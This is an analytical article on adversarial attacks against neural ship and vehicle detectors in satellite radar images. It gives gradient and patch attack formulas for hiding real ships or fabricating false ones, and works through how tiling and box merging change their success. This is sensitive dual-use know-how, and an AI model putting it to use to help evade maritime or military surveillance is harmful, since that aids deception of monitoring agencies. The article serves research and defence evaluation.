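# Adversarial attacks on ship and vehicle detectors in wide-area radar images

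## How a radar image is searched for ships and vehicles, and how the search can be attacked

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a moving radar that combines many echoes into one detailed image, by day or night and through cloud. A single satellite image can span hundreds of kilometres of sea or land. Most of that area holds nothing of interest, so monitoring agencies leave the first search to software. Increasingly, that software is a detector, a neural network that outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object it finds. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to its input that makes it miss a real ship or vehicle, or report one that does not exist. Researchers have produced both errors, so far in software and mostly on small crops of radar images. How well these attacks would work on a whole scene depends on how the radar forms the image and how the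 detector searches it.

### From echoes to an image

The radar transmits pulses of microwaves, a few centimetres in wavelength on many satellites, and records the strength and phase of each echo. Fine detail would normally require a very long antenna. At a wavelength of about 5 cm, a satellite would need one some 4,250 m long to reach a resolution of 10 m, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead records echoes from the same spot at many successive positions along its track, and a processor combines them as though one very long antenna had received them all.

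The calculation assumes that nothing in the scene moves in the meantime, so a ship moving towards or away from the radar appears in the wrong place, shifted along the flight direction. The shift is roughly the ship's speed along the line of sight multiplied by the ratio of its distance from the radar to the platform's speed. *The State-of-the-Art in Ship Detection in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Crisp, 2004), a review for the Australian defence department, gives this ratio as 115 seconds for Canada's Radarsat satellite. A ship moving at 5 metres per second along the line of sight would therefore be displaced by more than 500 m, and can appear beside its own wake.

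Each pixel records how much energy came back from one patch of ground or water. A smooth surface reflects the pulse away from the radar, so calm water looks black. Alaska Satellite Facility's *Introduction to SAR* gives rough limits: a surface reflects most of the pulse away if its relief is below 1/32 of the wavelength, and scatters the pulse in all directions, returning a strong echo, if its relief exceeds half the wavelength. Right angles return the strongest echoes, because a pulse that hits the corner between a vertical wall and a flat surface bounces twice and returns straight to the radar. NASA's *An Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) and Its Applications* (2024) explains that foliage scatters the energy in many directions, so only a fraction returns.

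A steel ship has many such corners, between deck and superstructure and between hull and water, as well as large flat plates that may face the radar directly. A truck or a tank on open ground has similar plates and corners on a smaller scale. Very strong echoes spill into the surrounding pixels and form a bright cross over the object. But a ship's brightness varies with its heading, and Crisp cites a study in which small wooden and fibreglass fishing boats did not show up in Radarsat images even on a calm sea.

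ESA, the European Space Agency, defines spatial resolution as a measure of the system's ability to tell adjacent targets apart, and pixel spacing as the distance between adjacent pixels. For a widely used product of Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, ESA lists a resolution of 20 by 22 m and a pixel spacing of 10 by 10 m. One resolution cell, the smallest area whose echo the radar can separate from its neighbours, thus covers more than four pixels. Even specialists confuse the two measures, as when the Alaska Satellite Facility page gives Sentinel-1's resolution as roughly 10 m, which is the pixel spacing.

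A 100 m ship in this product is ten pixels long but only five resolution cells long. Neighbouring pixels therefore share much of their echo, and an attack that sets each pixel independently can draw patterns finer than the radar could record. A small object can still be visible if it is brighter than everything else in its cell. Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar* notes that bright points much smaller than the resolution appear when they are suitably aligned with the radar.

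### Speckle and clutter

Even a uniform stretch of sea or grass looks grainy in a radar image. Each resolution cell contains many small reflectors, and their echoes reinforce one another in some cells and cancel in others. This grain is speckle. In an image from a single measurement, the intensity $I$ of a pixel follows a negative exponential distribution,

$$p(I) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{I}{\sigma}\right),$$

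where $\sigma$ is the true average reflectivity of the surface. The chance that a pixel exceeds $k$ times the average is then $e^{-k}$. For $k = 10$ that is about 45 pixels in a million, all of them plain water and all of them ten times too bright. Processors tame speckle by averaging $L$ independent measurements, or looks, which shrinks the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{L}$ and costs resolution. Speckle differs from ordinary noise in one respect: it comes out the same again if the radar repeats the acquisition under identical conditions, as NASA points out.

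Clutter is the echo from everything that is not a target. At sea most of it comes from ripples, and chiefly from ripples of one particular length, whose echoes add up in step. That length is

$$\lambda_B = \frac{\lambda_r}{2\sin\theta},$$

with $\lambda_r$ the radar wavelength and $\theta$ the angle between the beam and the vertical. A 6 cm radar that looks down at 38 degrees responds mainly to ripples about 5 cm long. Wind raises such ripples within moments, so the sea brightens with the wind and ships sink into the background. According to observations that Crisp reports from the European satellite ERS-1, ships longer than 50 m were visible in winds of 4 metres per second, while at 10 metres per second the limit had risen to 100 m. He also collects natural causes of false alarms from the literature. They include breaking waves, current boundaries, rocks, buoys, oil rigs, and ghost copies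 of bright features on land that the processing throws out over the water.

Detection is harder on land, where a vehicle's surroundings can be as bright as the vehicle itself. The clutter there includes woods, slopes and buildings, and *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues) also counts vehicles as clutter when the user is not looking for them. Buildings have the same right angles as a tank. Slopes that face the radar are compressed into narrow bright bands, and steep slopes that face away leave patches with no echo.

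### The older search

Before neural networks, the usual tool was the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which flags pixels much brighter than the clutter around them. A small window slides across the image, centered on the pixel under test. Around that pixel is a guard ring wide enough to hold the rest of a large ship, and then a background ring from which the method computes the mean $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of the local clutter. The pixel counts as a detection if it exceeds $\mu_b + t\sigma_b$. A simpler version for speckled images uses $t\mu_b$ as the threshold. If the speckle is exactly exponential and the mean exactly known, this version's false alarm probability is $e^{-t}$, so one false alarm per million pixels requires $t \approx 13.8$. Real seas fit these assumptions less well, and operators often set $t$ by trial and error. Crisp recommends masking out the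 land first and having a person check the remaining detections at the end. El-Darymli and colleagues observe that the method works poorly in mixed clutter or among crowded targets. For instance, a second ship in the background ring raises the threshold and can hide the first.

### Inside a neural detector

A neural detector replaces this fixed rule with weights learned from labelled images. The operator cuts the scene into tiles that fit the network's input size, and the network processes each tile in a few steps. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes these steps for YOLOv3, a popular detector of objects in everyday photographs. YOLOv3's successors are the targets in radar experiments such as those in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026).

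The early layers turn pixels into features, which are maps of numbers that respond to patterns such as an edge or a bright elongated blob. The network then lays grids of several scales over the image. For each grid cell, it predicts several candidate boxes, each with a centre, a width and a height. Each candidate also has a probability for every class and an objectness score $C$ between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the box contains any object. The confidence of a candidate is its objectness times its highest class probability, so an objectness of 0.9 and a highest probability of 0.8, for "ship", give a confidence of 0.72.

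Nearly all candidate boxes are empty, and a confidence threshold removes them. Several boxes usually remain around one ship. A final step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. This step is unrelated to suppression as a kind of attack. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

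Engineers train the network by minimising a detection loss, a single number that measures how wrong its output is. In YOLOv3 the loss is the sum of penalties for existence, position and class. The existence penalty is $-\ln C$ for a candidate that should contain an object and $-\ln(1-C)$ for one that should be empty, where $C$ is the network's confidence that the candidate contains an object. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights until the loss is small. Chow and colleagues describe their attack as the reverse of this process, because it adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed.

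### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that leads a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and a loss $J$, the change is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

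The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. The attack changes each pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the effect of such faint changes to networks behaving almost linearly. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all weights are the same size, noise typically shifts the output by only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so for a radar tile of 256 by 256 pixels the adversarial change has 256 times the effect. This also explains why a detector can cope with speckle and still fail under a much fainter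 pattern.

Radar researchers first used these methods to attack classifiers of target chips, which are small images already cropped around one target. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers mostly work of this kind, much of it from 2020 and 2021. Its references also include studies of detectors from 2023. One of these, *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research* (2023), applies gradient formulas to a ship detector.

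The step from classifier to detector is short on paper. The attacker puts the detection loss $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ in place of the classification loss, with $y$ now standing for all the true boxes and labels in the image. The one-step formula becomes $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{det}}(x, y))$. Most attacks repeat it in smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient each time:

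$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big[x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{det}}(x_i, y)\big)\Big].$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Chow and colleagues used ten steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 grey levels.

### Kinds of attack

Suppression makes a detector miss a real object, while fabrication makes it report an object that is not there. In the scheme of Chow and colleagues, the two differ only in the loss. For suppression, they set the desired output to "no objects" and change the image to lower the loss, with a minus sign in place of the plus above. Because every candidate should be empty, the loss reduces to the terms $-\ln(1-C)$, and each step pushes the objectness scores towards zero. For fabrication, they take the detector's normal output as the truth and change the image to raise the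 loss. Since nearly all candidates are empty, much of the increase comes from raising objectness where there is nothing. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), keeps only the objectness part of the loss for both attacks.

The general formula in the previous section also increases the detection loss, pushing the detector's output away from the true labels. When the detector's original output was correct, this is almost the same as the fabrication attack, and it does not favour either kind of error. An attacker who only maximises the detection loss should therefore expect a mixture of missed ships and false detections, which is what Zhang and colleagues report.

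Attacks differ, too, in where the perturbation goes. A whole-image perturbation alters every pixel slightly, and it presupposes that the attacker can get at the digital image. An adversarial patch changes one small region, with few limits on its strength there. In its usual form the patch $\delta$ simply replaces what was in that region:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x \odot (1 - M) + \delta \odot M,$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch is closer to something one could build, though on radar images the formula still edits pixels and leaves open which object or signal would produce them.

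Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the internals of the victim network, which are needed to compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker works without them, and can either query the victim and learn from its answers or compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the victim. Perturbations do transfer, but not always. In an experiment on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, one type of network misread 89.4% of adversarial digits made with its own gradient, and 40.9% of those made on a second network that had extra training against such attacks.

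Authors do not always use these labels consistently. Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for any image, and call it black-box because applying it requires no further access to the detector. By the definition above, it is a white-box attack, because they optimised the pattern on that same detector.

### Measuring the damage

The experiments repeatedly use three measures. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real objects that the detector misses. False positives per image (FPPI) is the average number of false detections per test image. Mean average precision (mAP) combines both kinds of error in one score. It is computed from a list of all detected boxes, ranked by confidence. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean,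 over all recall levels, of the best precision reached at that recall or higher. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes, so the two are equal when ships are the only class. In mAP50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, while mAP50–95 averages the score over this threshold and stricter ones.

In a hypothetical example, four tiles contain five ships, and the detector returns six boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The detector misses one of the five ships, so its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.2. It returns two false boxes over four tiles, so its false positives per image (FPPI) is 0.5. Precision is 1 for the first three ships found, 4/5 for the fourth and 0 for the missed ship, which averages 0.76. One attack might delete the third and fourth correct boxes, while another might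 keep all six boxes and add three false ones ranked above them.

| Case | FNR | FPPI | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Suppression of two ships | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Fabrication of three ships | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.40 |

The mean average precision (mAP) is the same after both attacks, although one hid two ships and the other hid none. The false negative rate (FNR) and false positives per image (FPPI) distinguish the two cases, but each value applies to only one confidence threshold, and lowering the threshold usually reduces missed ships but adds false detections. Different failures also produced nearly equal mAP scores on ordinary photographs, where Chow and colleagues reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector from 83.43% to 0.31% with a suppression attack, which stopped it from finding objects, and to 1.41% with a fabrication attack, which made it report objects everywhere.

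## One Sentinel-1 scene: why fooling a detector is a different problem

Most radar ship datasets consist of small image crops. *LS-SSDD-v1.0*, a dataset that Tianwen Zhang, Xiaoling Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, keeps whole scenes. It holds 15 Sentinel-1 images of busy waters, including Tokyo's port, the English Channel and the Singapore Strait. Each image covers a strip about 250 km wide. The team resized every image to 24,000 by 16,000 pixels and cut it into 600 tiles of 800 by 800 pixels, in 30 columns and 20 rows. Each tile is a little over 8 km across. In the published timings, Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, took 98 milliseconds per tile and 58.67 seconds per scene, which is consistent with 600 tiles.

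The average ship in the dataset covers 381 pixels, roughly a 20-by-20 square, which is 0.06% of a tile and one millionth of the scene. In SAR-Ship-Dataset, the collection of 256-pixel crops on which Zhang and colleagues tested their attack, the average ship fills 1.73% of the image. An attacker who works on such a crop knows where the ship is and what the network will receive. With a full scene, the operator chooses where the tiles begin, and many tiles contain no ship.

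### One label or a million decisions

A classifier of target chips picks one label from a fixed list, and an attack succeeds if any wrong label scores highest. The list usually has no label for an empty image, so the attack can make the classifier call a tank a truck but can't hide the tank. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised a related objection to early attacks on traffic signs: no application needs a label for a close crop of a sign, because a car has to find the sign first. The objection is weaker for radar, because some radar systems search a scene with a simple detector, cut out chips around the detections and pass these to a classifier. Attacks on chip classifiers can work against these systems, but only after the detector has found the target.

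A detector has to decide at every position whether anything is there. YOLOv2, the predecessor of the YOLOv3 detector described above, divides its input into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes in each cell, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). That makes 1,805 candidate boxes per image, so 600 tiles would produce 1,083,000.

To hide a ship, an attacker has to lower the confidence of every candidate box that covers it below the detection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three boxes cover a ship, with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.70. Normally, non-maximum suppression keeps the first and deletes the other two as duplicates. If the attack lowers only the first to 0.3, non-maximum suppression keeps the box at 0.85 instead, and the operator still sees a ship. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same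 problem for detectors that work with proposals. Proposals often number in the thousands per image, and *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) notes that with a single proposal the task would be reduced to fooling a classifier.

Choosing which boxes to attack is also hard. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a study of patches that can change shape and position, considers two strategies from earlier work. One attacks the most confident box, but which box is most confident can change after each step, making the search for a good patch region unstable. The other treats all boxes on the object equally, including many that fit it badly and draw the patch towards poor positions.

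Detectors also use an object's surroundings. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) points out that pixels outside a box can influence its label. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists this context as one of three reasons why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. The others are that a detector has to learn where an object is as well as what it is, and that it outputs positions as well as probabilities. The last reason seems weak for suppression, because an attacker who only wants to hide a ship can lower its objectness without changing its predicted position or class. Context could make hiding a ship harder, since a wake might still reveal one whose own pixels have been altered. It could also help an attacker, who might be able to help hide a ship by changing only the water around it.

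Gradient attacks on classifiers also work on detectors once the attacker swaps the loss, so *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* goes too far in calling attack techniques for classifiers inapplicable to detectors. Attacks that depend on one design do not carry over, though. For example, an attack on the proposals of Faster R-CNN cannot be used on a single-stage detector, which predicts its boxes directly. Most of the best entries in a 2021 competition to find fishing vessels in radar images were single-stage, according to *xView3-SAR* (2022). One of these networks outputs an objectness map of the whole image, plus one label for vessel or non-vessel and another for fishing. An attacker could also leave such a network's detection in place and flip the vessel label, so that the ship passes for a fixed structure.

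The large number of candidates helps an attacker who wants to fabricate a detection. One out of a million is enough if it clears the threshold and no higher-scoring box overlaps it.

### When only part of a perturbation arrives

Attackers usually assume that the network receives the perturbation exactly as they designed it. In *ULAN*, Du, Bi and colleagues (2022) tested what they call perturbation offset, where the network's input window covers only part of the perturbed region.

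The experiments used MSTAR target chips, which show ten types of mostly military vehicles, and attacked six classifiers that labelled about 93% to 98% of the test chips correctly. Three existing methods produced universal perturbations that filled the whole input of 88 by 88 pixels. ULAN, the method the paper proposes, trains a network to generate a perturbation of 44 by 44 pixels, a quarter of the area. ULAN places it using a heatmap of the pixels that contribute most to a substitute classifier's output, and these pixels lie mostly on the vehicle.

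For the offset test, Du and colleagues put each altered image back into its 128-pixel original and cut out a new 88-pixel window at random. If both windows fall uniformly at random, the new one still contains about 71% of the perturbation on average, displaced by about 14 pixels along each axis. One whole-image method had cut a ResNeXt50 classifier's accuracy to 17.5%, and the shift brought it back up to 57.1%. Across all six classifiers, accuracy recovered by 9 to 40 percentage points under the three whole-image methods, but by at most about 2 points under ULAN. When the aim was one particular wrong label, the success rate fell by 31 to 50 points for the whole-image methods and by 3 to 7 for ULAN.

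Du and colleagues credit the placement on the target, which keeps the perturbation and the vehicle in the same window. Their results suggest that training with shifts also helps. When they enlarged ULAN's perturbation to the full 88 by 88 pixels, more than 80% of the altered images still worked after a shift, which they attribute to the shifts included in ULAN's training. A whole-image attack trained with shifts might therefore survive them too.

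These results are for classifiers, but a detector faces the same situation when a scene is tiled. Suppose an attacker perturbs an 800-pixel square centred on a ship, and the operator's tile grid is positioned at random. The tile containing the ship then includes 56% of the perturbation on average. The chip results suggest that this would weaken the attack, but don't show by how much. A perturbation confined to the ship stays in the same tile as the ship, unless a seam between tiles cuts through both. If the tiles don't overlap, a seam would cut through about 5% of ships that measure 20 by 20 pixels.

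### One ship in four tiles

Seams between tiles cause errors even when nobody attacks. In *Deep Mangoes* (2019), a study of fruit detection in orchard photographs, a grid splits one object into four parts and the network detects each of them. If the parts are too small, it finds none. Operators therefore let neighbouring tiles overlap. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) uses 15% overlap by default, and *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) uses 30%. With overlap, the detector can also find an object in one tile after missing it in another. *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019) reports that this happened often in satellite photographs.

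With 30% overlap, an 800-pixel tile begins every 560 pixels, and covering the scene takes 1,247 tiles instead of 600. Away from the scene's edges, 18% of positions lie in four tiles, 49% in two and 33% in one.

Take a ship in one of the four-tile areas and an attack that hides it in any single tile with probability 0.4. If the operator keeps every ship that at least one tile reports, the attack has to succeed four times. When the tiles are independent, the probability of that is

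$$0.4^4 \approx 0.026,$$

and when they always fail together it is 0.4. For fabrication at the same rate, one success is enough. The probability is

$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$$

for independent tiles and again 0.4 for tiles that fail together.

The true value probably lies between these extremes. The same network processes the same ship pixels four times, so its errors should be related. They may still differ, because the ship sits at a different position in each tile. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, found that modern detectors of every common design react to a shift of even one pixel. Also, not every ship appears in four tiles. Averaged over all positions in the scene, independent tiles would lower the success rate of suppression from 0.4 to 0.21 and raise that of fabrication to 0.60.

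Much depends on how the operator merges the boxes. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* applies non-maximum suppression to the boxes of all tiles at once. This removes duplicates, but a box that only one tile supports survives. *Segmentation of arbitrary features in very high resolution remote sensing imagery* (2024) recommends a different rule for a related task, labelling every pixel: keep only the central part of each tile, so that one tile decides each position. An operator could also demand that two tiles agree. For independent tiles, the three rules give these probabilities of success:

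| Rule for a position in four tiles | Suppression | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| A box from one tile is enough | 0.026 | 0.87 |
| Two tiles must agree | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| One tile alone decides | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A rule that makes ships harder to hide thus makes false ships easier to plant. Becker and colleagues propose a method that favours fewer false ships. It combines the predictions of all tiles before choosing any boxes, with weights that add up to one at each position, and a tile with no detection contributes zero. In the middle of an area covered by four tiles, each tile has a weight of one quarter. If only one tile detects a ship, with confidence 0.9, the combined score is 0.225, leaving aside an extra pass over the whole image that the method includes. This would remove many fabricated ships, but also a real ship that an attack had hidden in three of the four tiles. Becker and colleagues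 tested the method on aerial photographs without any attack, so its effect on attacks is inferred from the formula.

### False alarms in a mostly empty scene

Because ships are rare, even a very small error rate fills the list of detections with false ones. If a scene contains 100 ships and the detector wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the million or so candidates, it reports about 108 ships that do not exist. Even if the detector found every real ship, more than half of its detections would be false.

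Experiments on crops cannot measure this error rate. According to *LS-SSDD-v1.0*, every image in the earlier ship datasets contains at least one ship because their makers discarded the empty ones. On 100 crops from one of these datasets, Zhang and colleagues' patch raised the false positives per image (FPPI) from 0.043 to 1.021. The large scene has room for 5,859 crops of that size, so simple multiplication would predict about 250 false alarms without an attack and almost 6,000 with one.

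Both predictions are unfounded. The attacked figure comes from crops that all contain a ship with a patch on it, whereas most of the scene has neither. The figure without an attack comes from the surroundings of ships, where a false box may be a second box on the same hull. It gives no information about farmland, cities or open water. The expected number of false alarms in a scene is

$$F = n_s f_s + n_e f_e,$$

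where $n_s$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of tiles with and without ships, and $f_s$ and $f_e$ are the false alarms per tile in each group. Crops measure only $f_s$.

Suppose 60 tiles contain ships and 540 do not, and $f_s$ is 0.043. The scene then produces 8 false alarms if $f_e$ is 0.01 and 273 if $f_e$ is 0.5. An attack on ten ships in ten different tiles that adds about one false box per ship would more than double the first total but raise the second by 4%. The false negative rate (FNR) needs no correction for empty tiles, since they have no ships to miss. It can still change between crops and scenes because of tiling and differences in clutter.

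One experiment with the dataset shows how strongly $f_e$ depends on training. When Faster R-CNN was trained only on tiles with ships, 76.27% of the boxes it reported on the test scenes were false. When the empty tiles were included in training, the share fell to 26.26%. Taking into account how many ships each version found, false boxes fell from about 262 per 100 real ships to about 28. The mean average precision (mAP) barely changed, from 74.09% to 74.80%. A detector with a respectable mAP can therefore report more false ships than real ones even without an attack.

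### Open sea and harbour

The empty tiles vary, and the same detector behaves very differently on open water than near land. The dataset paper attributes this difference to interference from land and harbour facilities.

| Faster R-CNN, trained with empty tiles | Offshore | Inshore |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 89.99% | 46.76% |
| Real ships missed | 8.09% | 46.32% |
| Reported boxes that are false | 17.18% | 44.04% |

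Other detectors did worse. YOLOv3 missed 74% of all ships and 89% of those inshore, while the later YOLOv5 model that Zhang and colleagues attacked missed only 4% of ships in its clean crops. The crops explain only part of this gap, because the models and their training also differ. Still, a detector that finds nearly every ship is not a safe basis for predictions about coasts. The coastal problem persists in newer work. *DN-AnchorNet* (2026) presents a detector built for coastal scenes, and the best results in its comparison were average precisions of 0.699 and 0.610 on the nearshore parts of two other datasets, both achieved by that detector.

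An attack's effect on the miss rate depends on these baselines. Suppose a suppression attack hides 40% of the ships that Faster R-CNN would otherwise find. The false negative rate (FNR) would rise from 8% to 45% offshore and from 46% to 68% inshore. The inshore FNR would be higher even though the attack hid only 21 of every 100 ships there, compared with 37 offshore, because the detector already missed nearly half of the inshore ships without an attack.

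On open water, the detector's list of ships is fairly short and reliable, so an analyst is likely to take a fabricated ship seriously and can check it against AIS broadcasts or a later satellite pass. Near a harbour, almost half the boxes are already false, so a fabricated ship is less likely to attract attention, but it adds to the false boxes that the analyst has to sort through.

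## Changing the whole image: attacks on ship detectors in the SSDD dataset, and training against them

The most direct way to attack a detector is to change every pixel of its input slightly. *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research* (Wei Gao, Yunqing Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to do this to radar ship detectors. The attack cut a detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 97.88% to 11.86%, and retraining on attacked images brought it back to 96.82%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper is vague about how strong the changes were and which images the retrained detector was tested on.

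The experiments use SSDD, a public dataset of small radar images. According to *RSTNet* (2026), a paper on detecting small targets, SSDD has 1,160 images containing 2,456 ships, taken by the satellites Sentinel-1, TerraSAR and Radarsat-2, with 928 images for training and 232 for testing. In *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) call most of SSDD's images easy, which helps explain the high score on clean images.

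The 2023 paper does not name a standard detector and refers only to the team's own earlier model. A conference version of the work, *Research on an Adversarial Attack Noise Enhancement Data Method* (Gao, Liu and colleagues), uses YOLOv3. Both versions report identical scores for clean images, random noise and the one-step gradient attack, so the attacked detector was probably a form of YOLOv3 in both.

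### The noise-adaptive attack

The attack starts with gradient ascent on the detection loss $L$. This works like the repeated steps described earlier, but uses the gradient itself instead of only its sign:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + r\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}.$$

The step size $r$ adapts to each pixel's recent gradients and is smaller where they have been larger.

Next, the attack draws a set $H$ of noise patterns from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\delta$. It adds each pattern to the current image, runs the detector $f$ on the result, and keeps the pattern with the highest loss:

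$$\eta_t = \arg\max_{\eta \in H} L\big(f(x_t + \eta), y\big),$$

where $y$ stands for the true boxes. It then merges the chosen noise with the image from the gradient ascent and repeats the procedure, while a limit $\epsilon$ keeps the total change small. Another parameter controls how much of the noise survives the merging. Preserving more of it weakens the attack, which is why Gao and colleagues (2023) need several rounds. Their merging formula contains symbols without clear definitions, so a reader could not rebuild the method exactly.

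The team chose normally distributed noise because it resembles noise in real radar systems, and a mean of zero because it leaves the average brightness unchanged. The resemblance is limited because speckle grows with the brightness of the surface, whereas this noise is equally strong on dark water and on a bright hull. The noise is also no longer random once a pattern has been selected for its effect on the detector.

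Selecting the best noise pattern probably contributes little by itself. In the linear model described earlier, a gradient-sign change to a 256-by-256 tile shifts the output 256 times as far as typical noise of the same strength, while the best of 100 random patterns would shift it only about 2.5 times as far. The gradient steps should therefore account for most of the attack's effect. The attack in the conference version reduced the mAP to 19.32%. That version gives formulas only for drawing and selecting noise, but it also mentions gradient ascent in passing, which is the more likely cause of so large a drop.

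The full results compare the new attack with five other changes to the images:

| Change to the images | mAP | Recall | Precision | "Success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 97.62% | 97.02% | 0% |
| Random noise | 93.58% | 93.36% | 93.12% | 6.2% |
| One-step gradient attack | 19.21% | 19.12% | 18.65% | 79.23% |
| AdvGAN | 17.32% | 17.12% | 16.53% | 80.18% |
| SI-NI | 16.12% | 15.68% | 15.52% | 82.69% |
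| TIM | 14.87% | 14.65% | 14.32% | 84.76% |
| Noise-adaptive attack | 11.86% | 11.83% | 11.27% | 82.5% |

AdvGAN trains a second network to produce the perturbations. SI-NI and TIM are multi-step gradient attacks with refinements that help perturbations transfer to other networks. The new attack beats TIM by three points of mAP, but the comparison does not include a run without the noise, so it is unclear whether the noise accounts for that margin.

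### What the scores leave open

Random noise lowered the detector's score by 4.3 points, and the one-step gradient attack lowered it by 78.7. This fits the theory that a perturbation's direction matters far more than its strength, provided that both perturbations were equally strong, but the paper does not give the size of any perturbation. It describes the new attack's "disturbance rate" as the lowest without defining the term or giving a value.

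Other studies do report the size of the change. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a study of radar target classifiers, gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the full brightness range with the typical change per pixel. The ratio for its one-step gradient attack is 31.24 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.7% of the brightness range, or about 7 of 255 grey levels.

Gao's team reports that the naked eye cannot see the changes, but speckle makes small changes easy to hide in a radar image. If grey levels are proportional to intensity, a stretch of sea with an average brightness of 60 has a speckle spread of about 30 grey levels after four looks. A change of 7 levels would be invisible against that speckle. It would be easier to see on calm, nearly black water.

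The "success rate" is also undefined. It cannot be just the share of ships that the attack hid, because TIM has a higher success rate than the new attack even though the detector found more ships under TIM. The text also describes the new attack as weaker than the one-step gradient attack, which contradicts the table. That sentence may have been left over by mistake from the conference version, whose attack was slightly weaker.

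Under the new attack, recall fell from 97.62% to 11.83%, so the false negative rate (FNR) rose from about 2% to 88%. The number of boxes hardly changed, though it would have fallen sharply if the attack had simply hidden ships. For every 100 real ships, the detector reported about 101 boxes on clean images, 3 of them false, and about 105 on attacked images, 93 of them false.

One explanation is that many boxes shifted. In the paper's example images, the detector missed some ships altogether, but other ships were still inside boxes that had shifted sharply. The usual scoring rule counts a badly shifted box twice, as a missed ship and as a false detection. For a box of 20 by 20 pixels, a sideways shift of 7 pixels brings the overlap below 0.5. At a pixel spacing of 10 m, that shift is 70 m, and an operator who looked there would still find the ship.

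The choice of threshold is another possible explanation. In each row, precision and recall are nearly equal and the mAP is slightly higher than the recall. This suggests that the team measured recall at one confidence threshold, perhaps chosen separately for each attack so that precision and recall roughly matched. A lower threshold would keep the number of boxes up even if the attack had reduced the confidence of every real detection. We can't tell these explanations apart from the scores, so the FNR of 88% is an upper estimate of how many ships an operator would miss if they checked the area around each box.

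Two later studies also attacked detectors of radar targets, and Ruan and colleagues classify both as whole-image attacks in their survey. They list *Impact investigation of adversarial samples on CNN-based SAR image target detectors*, a 2023 conference paper by Peng Zhou, Shunping Xiao and colleagues, among the attacks that use the one-step gradient method. They list *Conditional Random Field-Based Adversarial Attack Against SAR Target Detection* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) as an attack that finds its perturbation by optimising a loss function. A conditional random field is a statistical model that links the values at neighbouring positions instead of treating each position separately.

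### Who could change every pixel

A ship's crew could not produce such a perturbation at sea. One tile of the Sentinel-1 scene described earlier covers nearly 70 square kilometres, and the crew would have to adjust the echo from every part of it. Gradient attacks also brighten some pixels and darken others, often side by side. A reflector on a buoy can add an echo, but darkening a patch of open sea would require calmer water or a signal whose waves cancel the echo's. The crew also could not create any detail finer than a resolution cell.

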